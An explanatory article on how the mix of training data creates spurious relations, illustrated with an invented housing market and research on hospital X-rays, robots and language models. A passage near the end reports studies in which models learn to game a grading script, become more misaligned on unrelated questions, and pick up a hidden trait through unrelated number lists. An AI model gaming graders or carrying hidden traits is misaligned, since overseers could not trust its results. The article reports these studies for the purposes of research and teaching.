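Jordan's example depends on small homes being concentrated in expensive places. Official French figures support one part of this, that prices differ by place. *Higher housing prices in densely populated and tourist areas* (Bertrand, 2024), published by the French statistics office INSEE, reports that average prices in mainland France rise with population density, from the lowest in rural areas to the highest in the centres of major conurbations. But tourism also raises prices, and in areas with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants the most central homes are not the most expensive.

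One house in ten sells for less than 850 euros per square metre, and one apartment in ten for more than 8,240. At those prices, a 50 m² apartment would cost 412,000 euros and a 150 m² house 127,500. The house would have to be almost ten times the size of the apartment to cost as much. These prices come from the two ends of the market, but they show that differences in price per square metre can easily outweigh differences in size. If small homes are mostly in expensive places, a model without location could well learn that small homes cost more in total.

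It is less certain that small homes are mostly in expensive places, and this probably depends on the area the data cover. If the data include a big city and the countryside, small homes may be more common in the city because expensive land is a reason to build small and more of the homes are apartments. Within a single city, small homes may be mostly in cheaper neighbourhoods. Bajari and colleagues contrast small homes in low-income neighbourhoods with million-dollar homes in exclusive ones. In data like that, leaving out the neighbourhood would make extra space appear to add too much to the price, rather than reduce it.

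The main risk with sales from one city is therefore that the model's effect of size is too large, while with sales from a whole country it is that the effect is too small or negative. The two errors could partly cancel out in a national dataset, since it contains both kinds of difference.

### Price per square metre and the fixed charge for location

Small homes often cost more per square metre than large ones, and it is easy to mistake this for the relation in Jordan's example. In the running example, the price per square metre falls with size even within the city, where every extra square metre adds 2 thousand to the total:

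| Home | Price (thousands) | Price per m² (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| City, 45 m² | 540 | 12.0 |
| City, 60 m² | 570 | 9.5 |
| City, 75 m² | 600 | 8.0 |
| Suburb, 125 m² | 300 | 2.40 |
| Suburb, 140 m² | 330 | 2.36 |
| Suburb, 155 m² | 360 | 2.32 |

Price per square metre falls as a home gets larger because each home's price includes a fixed amount, 450 thousand in the city and 50 thousand in the suburbs, which a larger home spreads over more square metres. If the owner of a 60 m² city home adds 20 m², the total price rises from 570 to 610 thousand, while the price per square metre falls from 9.5 to about 7.6 thousand. A model trained to predict price per square metre should therefore lower its output when the floor area increases, so anyone running a directional test on it has to convert the output to a total price first.

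Buyers in real markets also seem to pay for location partly as a fixed sum. Banzhaf and Mangum (2026), in *Capitalization as a Two-Part Tariff*, call this sum a "ticket" to enter a neighbourhood, which buyers pay on top of a price for each unit of land or housing. In their theory, the ticket comes from limits on building. If developers can divide land freely, a small lot can't cost more per square metre than a large one for long, because developers would split large lots into small ones and sell them at a profit. The price is then proportional to size and there is no ticket. If zoning or another obstacle caps the number of lots, the right to have any home in the area becomes scarce, and buyers pay for it however much land they get.

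Banzhaf and Mangum tested this on home sales from more than 140 US metropolitan areas. They divided these areas into over 23,000 neighbourhoods by elementary school zone and ranked the neighbourhoods by amenities such as school test scores, air quality and distance to the city centre. In an average market, a median-sized home would cost $40,200 more in a neighbourhood at the 75th percentile of this ranking than in one at the 25th. The ticket accounts for $31,100 of this difference, or 77%. In a more heavily regulated market, the ticket for the better neighbourhood rises to $42,200. Tickets were also larger in markets with older housing, so regulation may not be the only cause.

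A fixed charge for location makes it easier for a small home in a good area to cost more than a large one elsewhere. If location only multiplied the price per square metre, an expensive area would add little to the price of a very small home, but with a fixed charge, even the smallest home's price includes most of the premium.

Tickets also matter when a developer adds location to a model. Hedonic regressions often predict the logarithm of the price, so each attribute changes the price by a fixed percentage. Banzhaf and Mangum argue that this form is wrong when tickets exist, and that it generally understates what poorer households are willing to pay for amenities. In the running example, a log-price model with a city column would get the sign of floor area's effect right, but it would value an extra 20 m² at about 58 thousand for a typical city home and about 33 thousand for a typical suburban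 one. The true figure is 40 thousand for both.

Errors like these cost owners money when a valuation determines a bill. Suppose a tax office in the invented market charged 1% of each home's value a year and used the previous section's straight-line model, which has no location column. The model would overvalue the average suburban home, worth 330 thousand, by about 25 thousand and undervalue the average city home, worth 570 thousand, by the same amount. The suburban owner would pay about 250 a year too much, and the city owner about 250 too little.

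## How the mix of the training data creates or removes the relation

So far, half the homes in the running example have been in the city. Suppose the developer leaves the market alone, with the same prices and the same spread of sizes in each place, and changes only the share of city homes in the training data. The omitted-variable formula then gives these slopes:

| City homes in the training data | Fitted slope (thousands per m²) |
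|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 0.90 |
| 2.4% | about 0 |
| 5% | −0.87 |
| 10% | −1.60 |
| 25% | −2.21 |
| 50% | −2.38 |
| 75% | −2.21 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

A model trained only on suburban homes learns the true slope of price against floor area, because location does not vary and floor area can't act as a clue to it. If one home in a hundred is in the city, the slope falls by more than half, and if about one in 42 is, it falls to zero. So few city homes can have this effect because they are much smaller and more expensive than the suburban ones.

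Equal numbers of city and suburban homes give the worst result, because location varies most when both places are equally common. Balancing a dataset, which is common advice, can therefore make the result worse if it is done in the obvious way, by evening up the counts. A developer can discard cases from the larger group (undersampling), repeat cases from the smaller one (oversampling), or make errors on the smaller group count for more during training (reweighting). If 5% of the homes in the data are in the city, the slope is −0.87. Counting each city home 19 times gives the two places equal weight and lowers the slope to −2.38.

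### Balancing size within each place

What needs balancing is size within each place. If city and suburban homes had the same average size, floor area would be uncorrelated with location and the slope would be 2 at any city share. The developer could move towards this by replacing some of the homes with large city homes, averaging 140 m², and small suburban ones, averaging 60 m². With equal numbers from each place, and a fraction r of the homes in each place replaced, the slope is

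2 − 4.38 × (1 − 2r)

It turns positive once r passes 27%, and it reaches the true value when r is half.

In the invented market, few city homes are the same size as suburban ones. If sizes follow a bell curve in each place, a dataset of 5,000 city homes and 5,000 suburban homes contains only about 38 pairs matched by size. Undersampling to just those pairs would discard more than 99% of the data.

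Keeping only homes of roughly similar size, instead of matching them, can make the spurious relation worse. Suppose the developer keeps every home between 90 and 110 m². The remaining city homes average about 95 m² and the suburban ones about 105 m², so the gap in size is small, but the city homes still cost about 381 thousand more. The fitted slope is now about −21, far worse than before.

*Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992), a review of selection problems in sociology, explains that selecting cases by a measured input leaves least-squares estimates unbiased when the model is properly specified. A model without location is not properly specified, so its slope depends on which sizes of home the developer keeps. Keeping only homes under 100 m² would give a slope of about 1.8, because almost all of those homes are in the city.

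### Pooling sources that differ

Developers often build large datasets by combining smaller ones. Suppose an estate agency has records of 5,000 suburban sales, which give a slope of 2 for price against size. It then buys 125 records from a city agency, whose data also give a slope of 2. The combined data give a slightly negative slope.

Pooling changes the slope when the sources differ in both the input and the outcome. If the city agency's homes were as large as the suburban ones, or if a city address added nothing to the price, the combined slope would still be 2.

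Robots trained on pooled data have shown the same problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes from many separate datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of those datasets, all three models consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different one.

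One test with a real robot arm used a model fine-tuned on two sets of demonstrations, each with a different task and camera position. When the model was given one task from the other task's camera position, it succeeded only 20% of the time and often performed the task that belonged to that camera position. Adding demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behaviour. Adding artificially generated views from the opposite camera position instead raised success to 55%.

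Adding more camera positions to the training data did not help by itself. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero, because every position now identified a task. The housing equivalent would be to add many more towns, each with homes of a single size.

### Adding a second hospital

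*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often pooling does harm. It used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images, and treated each collection as one hospital. The task was to predict nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, the presence of any of them, and no finding.

For each label, researchers trained one neural network on images from a single hospital and another on the same images plus images from a second hospital. They tested both networks on held-out images from both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each and nine labels made 108 comparisons.

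The test images fell into four groups: patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals. The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group where it did worst. Unlike average accuracy, it cannot be high if the network misses most of the sick patients at one hospital.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. The added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test, so they made the training data more like the test data and should have been the most helpful kind to add. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined data down to the size of the original set, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. Both networks were then trained on the same number of images, so the harm came from the composition of the data. The extra images in the first comparison had apparently offset some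 of this harm.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to differences between collections in how common each disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. Within either collection, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict which patients are ill, but in the combined data an image from the first is about five times as likely to show pneumonia. X-ray images carry traces of the hospital that took them, so a network can use the hospital to help predict pneumonia (the next section explains why networks do).

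To test whether the networks had started using the hospital to predict disease, the images were split by whether a certain rule classified them correctly. The rule predicts disease for every image from the hospital where the disease is more common, and no disease for every image from the other. It is right about sick patients at the first hospital and healthy ones at the second, and these images form the shortcut group. The rest form the leftover group. A network that got better at recognising disease should not become less accurate on either group, while one that had started using the hospital should become more accurate on the shortcut group and less accurate on the leftover group. The networks showed this second pattern in 37 of the 47 harmed cases.

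Part of the harm could have a simpler cause, which is that adding a hospital with few cases of a disease lowers the disease's share of the training data and can make a network less likely to predict it at any hospital. For most of the individual diseases, worst-group accuracy did fall more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one, which is consistent with both explanations. But predicting disease less often everywhere would lower accuracy for sick patients and raise it for healthy patients at both hospitals, so it doesn't readily produce the shortcut pattern.

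Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but rarely for pneumonia, although the rates of both diseases differ widely between hospitals. Cardiomegaly is easier to see on an X-ray, which Compton and colleagues suggest made the networks rely less on the hospital as a clue.

### What balancing achieved

Compton and colleagues also tried to remove the relation between hospital and disease by discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. The hospital then no longer predicts the disease. Equalizing the number of homes from each place does not target the relation directly in this way.

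Adding a second hospital's data had done harm in 47 cases. Balancing the combined data improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of them, but training on the balanced data from both hospitals did better than training on the original hospital's data alone in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases that had gained from the second hospital.

The results also depended on which hospital was added. Each figure in this table covers 27 comparisons with the original hospital alone:

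| Added collection | Worst-group accuracy fell, unbalanced | Worst-group accuracy fell, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |

Adding data from a balanced hospital did harm in about a fifth of the comparisons, compared with 43% before balancing. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to the hospital clue. Discarding healthy patients' images also raises the share of sick patients in the training data, which should by itself make a network more likely to predict disease.

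Balancing can fail partly because it throws data away. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the dataset fixed, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of comparisons, down from about a quarter. They did not test reweighting, which would have kept all the images, but they cite earlier work in which it gave results similar to undersampling, though not necessarily better ones.

Another reason is that hospital and disease can be unrelated across the whole dataset but still related among images that look alike. Suppose a certain shadow appears on an X-ray if the patient is ill or hospital A's scanner took the picture. Hospitals A and B each contribute 100 patients, half of them ill, so hospital and disease are unrelated overall. All 100 images from A have the shadow, as do the 50 from ill patients at B. Two thirds of the shadowed images therefore come from ill patients, and a network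 that relies on the shadow will wrongly label every healthy patient at A as ill.

If the images also made the hospital obvious, the network could learn to rely on the shadow only at B. Balancing is therefore less reliable when the images only partly reveal the hospital. Compton and colleagues take this argument from earlier theoretical work and offer one piece of weak evidence for it. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the networks trained on that label held the least information about the hospital, but that information was still enough to identify the hospital 93% of the time, compared with 99% for other labels.

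Balancing also cannot correct targets that already contain the relation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied strong models trained on labels produced by a weaker model. If the weaker model had learned a spurious relation, making the newly labelled data more balanced reduced the strong model's improvement over the weaker one. In the housing example, if the developer trained a new model on the faulty model's price estimates instead of real sale prices, the slope would be −2.38 for any mix of homes.

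### Choosing which source to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied how to choose a second source of training data for a model that should predict well at one hospital. They trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

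Data from the same source could improve performance at one hospital and reduce it at another. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Shen and colleagues looked for a way to predict this without training a full model on every combination. They trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its confidence as a measure of how different the hospitals were. This measure had a modest correlation (−0.30) with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other. Differences in death rates or in patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with that performance, so summary statistics may not show which sources are compatible.

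For hospital 199, the choice of sources mattered more than the amount of data:

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500, even though the AUC rose. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall at hospital 199, so neither change is strong evidence.

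Choosing similar sources helps someone like the lender, who wants accurate predictions for cases like the existing ones. It doesn't help an owner planning an extension, because the most similar source has the same mix of homes and would leave the slope at −2.38.

### Uneven coverage

A single source can also have a misleading mix if it covers some parts of a population better than others. Suppose 2% of the homes in a region are in the city. A complete record of sales would give a slope of 0.21, which is far too low but has the right sign. If the developer instead collects data from a website where city homes are three times as likely to appear as other homes, city homes make up 5.8% of the data and the slope becomes −1.04.

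Online housing data have gaps of this kind. *Online Rental Housing Market Representation and the Digital Reproduction of Urban Inequality* (2019) examined how well listings on Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, represent the American rental market. *Housing Search in the Age of Big Data* (2020) describes the method and results. The study compared the number of listings with the number of vacant rental homes in each of 12,505 census tracts (small areas used for official statistics) in the core cities of the 50 largest metropolitan areas.

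Listings were concentrated in whiter and wealthier areas. Other things equal, areas with higher incomes and education levels had better coverage, and areas with larger Black or Latino populations had worse coverage. Neither paper fitted a price model to show how this uneven coverage changes the estimated effect of floor area. It could raise or lower the estimate, depending on how home sizes differ between well-covered and poorly covered areas.

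### Selection on the outcome

Coverage does a different kind of damage when it depends on the price itself. In the running example, city homes are smaller to begin with, but a price limit can link size to location even where they are unrelated. Suppose a market has only ten homes, with the same five sizes in each place and prices that follow the usual rule:

| Floor area (m²) | Suburban price (thousands) | City price (thousands) |
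|---|---|---|
| 60 | 170 | 570 |
| 80 | 210 | 610 |
| 100 | 250 | 650 |
| 120 | 290 | 690 |
| 140 | 330 | 730 |

A line fitted to all ten homes has a slope of 2. If the data instead come from a website that accepts only homes priced at 620 thousand or less, they include all five suburban homes but only the two smallest city homes. The city homes in the data then average 70 m² and the suburban ones 100 m², and the fitted slope is about −1.1.

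Two things that both affect whether a case enters the data can become related within the data, even if they are unrelated outside it. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) warned in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that it could distort studies of people who were in hospital, had been tested or had volunteered.

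*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes a misleading correlation created by who was tested for COVID early in the pandemic. Those tested were mostly severely ill people and health workers, who took tests often because of their exposure. Within this group, health workers were much less likely than the others to have severe COVID, so their job appeared to protect them. The data included few mildly ill people in other jobs, who would have made the comparison fair.

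Adding a location column would restore the slope of 2 in the ten-home example, but only because its prices have no noise. Suppose instead that the city has two homes of each size, one selling for 40 thousand above the rule and the other for 40 thousand below it. The website accepts both 60 m² homes but only the cheaper home at 80 m² and at 100 m². A line fitted to these four homes has a slope of about 0.9, and a location column would not correct it because all four are in the city.

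Winship and Mare explain the same effect with a study of education and income that includes only people earning less than $15,000. At every level of education, the limit excludes people whose incomes are unusually high for their schooling, and it excludes more of them at higher levels. Education therefore seems to raise income less than it actually does. They add that such selection can bias an estimate in either direction when a model has several inputs.

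Restricting data to a narrow enough range can hide a relation entirely. *Beauty Too Rich for Use* (Hamermesh and Leigh, 2021) analysed 715 billionaires from the 2008 *Forbes* list. As a group, they were better educated than average and better-looking than average for their age. But within the group, neither a college degree nor attractiveness, as rated by 16 students, had a statistically significant relation to wealth. Hamermesh and Leigh considered whether this was due to errors in the ratings and wealth figures, or to billionaires with photographs being unusual, but concluded that the most likely explanation was the restriction to extreme wealth. A degree would not help a model trained on this list to predict wealth, but this would be a poor guide to the value of a degree for anyone else.

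### Mixtures of text

Language models learn from mixtures of web pages, books, code and other text. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), the proportions substantially affect performance, and finding good ones by trial and error is expensive, so researchers try to predict them from smaller experiments. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) compares this search to experiments on blends of ingredients. Researchers vary each source's share of the text and measure how well the resulting model predicts held-out text or performs other tasks. They can use these scores to find a mixture that works well on average, but not to tell which relations a model has learned from it.

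In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers created a spurious correlation just by deleting training examples. From a set of restaurant reviews, they kept only the positive ones that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that did not. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned. Each remaining review could be genuine and correctly labelled, so checking them one by one would not have revealed the problem.

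In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, always appeared in one grammatical form. The largest model then completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. The smallest fell from 93% to 42%, so a larger model did not solve the problem. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. But random words in the same pattern sharply reduced accuracy, so the models were not relying on grammar alone.

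*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to the changing share of city homes. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through unrelated data. They mixed these lists with ordinary ones, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, and fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the mixture.

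The total stayed fixed at 30,000 examples, and only the share that came from the German-speaking model varied. At 0% and at 100%, the new model never answered Michael in German. At 30%, it did so 58.7% of the time. As with the city and suburban homes, the effect appeared only when the two sources were mixed.

A model trained on 5,000 of the German speaker's lists gave no German answers, but adding 100,000 ordinary lists raised the rate to 72%. The amount of data does not explain this increase, because training on twenty times as many of the German speaker's lists alone gave a rate of at most 4%.

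Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the German speaker's lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name or the trait, so they shift the association to the name. If the two kinds of list differ only in the name, the share of the trait that the new model shows to Michael is

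L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

Here p is the number of lists from the German speaker and n the number of ordinary ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, during training. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 when all 30,000 lists come from the German speaker and about 0.83 when half do.

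The formula matches the rise and fall but puts the peak at about 50%, whereas the experiment's peak was at 30%. Clarke and colleagues report that the peak's position varied between repeated runs, and they treat the formula only as a simplified hypothesis. The mixture leads the language model to the feature that really does distinguish the two sources, unlike in the housing example, where it leads the model to attribute the effect of location to floor area.

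Clarke and colleagues found a similar but more worrying pattern. They trained a model on examples of gaming a grading script, all with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when the gaming examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks. A developer who tested the gaming examples by training a model on them alone would have seen little sign of the problem.

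## Why training adopts the relation and accuracy scores miss it

The mix of cases determines which relations a dataset contains. Models learn those relations because training only minimizes average error on the recorded cases. A feature can lower this error whether it affects the price or merely accompanies something that does.

In the running example, with half the homes in the city, average error ranks three simple rules like this:

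| Rule | Typical error (thousands) | Share of price variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 450 for every home | 124 | 0% |
| 250 + 2 × area | 200 | −161% |
| 688 − 2.38 × area | 70 | 68% |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The share of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of prices. It is negative when a rule does worse than predicting the average price for every home.

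The rule 250 + 2 × area has the true effect of size, and it comes last. Without a location column it prices every city home 200 thousand too low and every suburban home 200 thousand too high. The fitted line has the wrong sign and explains about 68% of the variance. For any slope, if the base price is adjusted to suit it, the average squared error in this market is

4,932 + 1,825 × (slope + 2.38)²

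Training searches for the slope that minimizes this. If the search started at the correct slope of 2, the slope would fall through zero and settle at −2.38.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026), a perspective paper, argues that training on average error in a single setting gives a model no incentive to separate causal features from spurious ones. It also argues that a model restricted to causal features would stay accurate when the setting changes, assuming those features predict the outcome in the same way everywhere. That restriction would not help the housing model, because a missing variable like location breaks the assumption. Floor area is a causal feature, but without location in the model, its relation to price changes with the share of city homes.

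### The held-out score

The fitted line also explains about 68% of the variance in prices on held-out homes from the same mix. A line with the correct slope would again do worse than predicting the average price for every home.

The fault appears when someone uses the model on suburban homes alone. A 170 m² suburban home is worth 390 thousand, but the model prices it at about 283 thousand.

The typical error across all suburban homes is still 70 thousand, but suburban prices vary much less than prices in the whole market. Guessing the suburban average of 330 thousand for every home there would give a typical error of 30 thousand. The share of variance explained therefore falls from 68% for the whole market to about −450% for the suburbs.

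Breaking the errors down by place would not reveal the problem by itself, since the typical error in the city is also 70 thousand. The developer would have to compare each place's typical error with how much prices vary there, or plot predictions against actual prices there and see that one falls as the other rises.

In many real datasets, error rates differ between groups, and an average hides this. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained the language model BERT to recognise toxic online comments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%. They divided the test comments into 16 groups by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities, such as a religion or gender, it mentioned. Accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%.

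### What a flexible model learns

A straight line has to give every extra square metre the same effect. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, can learn the average price at each size separately. With enough homes from this market, it would learn

predicted price = 50 + 2 × size + 400 × (probability that a home of that size is in the city)

When sizes follow a bell curve in each place, that probability is

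1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.356 × (size − 100)))

It is close to 1 for small homes, one half at 100 m² and close to 0 for large homes:

| Size (m²) | Probability of a city address | Predicted price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | over 99.9% | 570 |
| 80 | 99.9% | 610 |
| 90 | 97% | 619 |
| 95 | 86% | 582 |
| 100 | 50% | 450 |
| 105 | 14% | 318 |
| 110 | 3% | 281 |
| 140 | under 0.1% | 330 |

The predicted price rises with size up to about 88 m², falls until about 112 m² and then rises again. At most sizes, floor area indicates where a home is, so the model gets the effect of extra space right. Between about 88 and 112 m², each extra square metre also makes a city address much less likely. At 100 m², the prediction drops by about 34 thousand per square metre, far steeper than the straight line's 2.38.

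Only about 3% of the homes are in the stretch where the curve falls, so errors there have little effect on the score. The curve explains about 97% of the variance in price, with a typical error of about 22 thousand. A developer who replaced the line with the flexible model would see the held-out score improve greatly and might conclude that the problem was gone. When a suburban owner adds 20 m² to a 140 m² home, the prediction correctly rises from 330 to 370 thousand. But when the owner of an 85 m² city home adds 25 m², the prediction falls from 618 to 281 thousand, although the home's value rises from 620 to 670 thousand. A directional test finds this error only if it tries sizes in the falling stretch, as the next section explains.

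The range of sizes over which predicted prices fall is narrow because city and suburban sizes hardly overlap. If the standard deviation of sizes in each place were 30 m² instead of 15 m², predicted prices would decrease as size rose from about 69 to 131 m², and 37% of the homes would be in that range. The decrease would be less steep, at most about 7 thousand per square metre.

This curve is what the model would learn from unlimited data. In a sample of 100 homes, only about three would be between 88 and 112 m², and many curves would fit them almost equally well. The curve the developer gets then depends on the kind of model and how it is trained.

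### When the intended signal is also available

The housing table doesn't directly record location, so the model can hardly avoid learning the spurious relation. Image and text models usually receive the information their developers want them to use, but they often rely on something else.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2020, in which Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and substituting another vehicle did not change the predictions. The result was the same with larger networks, groups of networks and training on deliberately altered images.

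Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. A held-out set with the same pairing could not reveal the bias, because a network that ignores the vehicles still gets every answer right.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* treats the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features, and by that measure networks generally do learn the vehicle features. A network may therefore learn features that its predictions don't reveal.

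Bigger models can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making models much larger than they needed to be to fit every training example could raise the error on minority groups, where the spurious relation fails, even as the average error fell. They suggested that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the few minority cases. They also found that discarding majority cases could reduce the error on minority groups, even though it left less training data.

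### How a shortcut crowds out the intended rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied theoretically how a small neural network trains on an artificial task. Each input is a long row of +1s and −1s. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut because it usually equals the label, and the remaining numbers are noise.

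Suppose a shortcut, copying the third number, fails in 10% of cases. It scores 90% on held-out data from the same mix and 0% on the exceptions, while the intended rule scores 100% on both. Unlike in the housing market, average error here favours the intended rule, so the objective alone cannot explain why a network would learn the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar trace the cause to the order in which the network learns. The weights on the third number grow exponentially early in training. The network soon classifies the majority of cases correctly and by a wide margin, so those cases then change the weights little. Learning slows before the network has learned the intended rule.

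They prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as the rows of numbers get longer. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut. The proof covers only the extreme case where the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the rows get longer. They have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

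What makes a feature easy to learn is less settled, and several recent papers point to different properties:

- *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) emphasises how much a feature varies in the raw data. It used images of coloured digits in which 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits green. Colour accounted for about 25% of all the variation between images, and networks picked it up early.
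- *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was easier to learn when it had a stronger correlation with the correct label. This ties the problem back to the composition of the data.
- *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied images that are best told apart by their texture. Networks learned from a few broad patterns of light and dark instead of the many fine details, although the details predicted the label better.

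The last result matters most for the housing comparison because it shows that networks do not always rely on the most predictive feature. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises controlled experiments in which non-linear models, especially deep ones, favoured features that were easy to learn. In the corresponding theory, linear models have no such bias. If that is right, the linear housing model gets its wrong sign entirely from the missing column and the mix of homes, whereas a neural network could also be biased towards features that are easy to learn.

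### When the intended signal is weak

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. If a recipient already has a dataset's inputs, a sender can convey the labels by describing a rule and listing corrections for the cases where it fails. A simple rule takes less space to describe but may need more corrections. Their theory predicts that a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the space saved on corrections is greater than the space added by the longer description.

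Suppose, for illustration, that the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right in 90% of cases, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per case, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 cases. If the shortcut is right in 99% of cases, the corrections take only about 0.08 bits per case, and the intended rule needs about 12,400 cases. If the intended signal is so weak that its rule is also right in only 90% of cases, that rule needs as many bits of correction as the 90% shortcut, and its total description stays longer however much data there is.

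This fits the hospital experiments, in which pooling did less harm when the disease was easy to see. It also qualifies the earlier warning about adding more data of the same kind, because more cases can help a model stop relying on a shortcut if the inputs contain a better signal and some cases contradict the shortcut. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly artificial benchmark. They also describe the opposite situation, in which the unreliable cue is the complex one and a smaller dataset keeps a model from learning it. Neither more data nor less helps with the housing table, because its inputs contain no better signal.

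### Errors in predicting a quantity

Most research on shortcuts concerns classification, in which a model assigns each case to a category. Predicting a house price is regression, because the answer is a quantity. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied regression models whose training data linked the quantity to an attribute that should not determine it.

A controlled experiment first compared classification with regression, using handwritten digits on red, blue or green backgrounds. In the classification task, the network identified the digit, and each colour usually appeared with certain digits during training. In the regression task, it estimated how far a 2 had been rotated, and each colour usually appeared with a certain range of angles. Both training sets had the same mix of colours and targets, and both test sets contained every combination equally often.

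On unfamiliar combinations, the classifier either worked or failed almost completely. The regression model's error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the range usually paired with that colour. A regression model can therefore seem accurate just outside the usual range but get steadily worse further out.

The straight-line housing model behaves this way. It prices a suburban home of about 146 m² correctly, and its error grows by 4.38 thousand for every square metre above or below that. Its price is 107 thousand too low at 170 m² and 238 thousand too low at 200 m². The flexible model fails more abruptly. Its error for a suburban home is almost zero at 120 m², 200 thousand at 100 m² and 400 thousand at 80 m². Regression errors can change abruptly when a model is in effect guessing which of two groups a case belongs to.

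Xu and colleagues then turned to four larger datasets:

- UTKFace has photographs of faces, from which the model estimates a person's age. The attribute is the person's ethnic group.
- SkyFinder has outdoor webcam images, from which the model estimates the temperature. The attribute is the camera.
- PovertyMap has satellite images, from which the model estimates a poverty index. The attribute is the country.
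- CodeNet has computer programs, for which a language model estimates the running time. The attribute is the programming language.

They divided each target into narrow ranges and counted the training cases for every combination of range and attribute, such as people of a certain age in one ethnic group. Ordinary average-error training gave these average errors on the test sets:

| Dataset | Over 100 training cases | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | None |
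|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (years) | 4.34 | 6.24 | 7.19 | 9.83 |
| SkyFinder (°C) | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.49 | 5.22 |
| PovertyMap (index points) | 0.256 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.744 |
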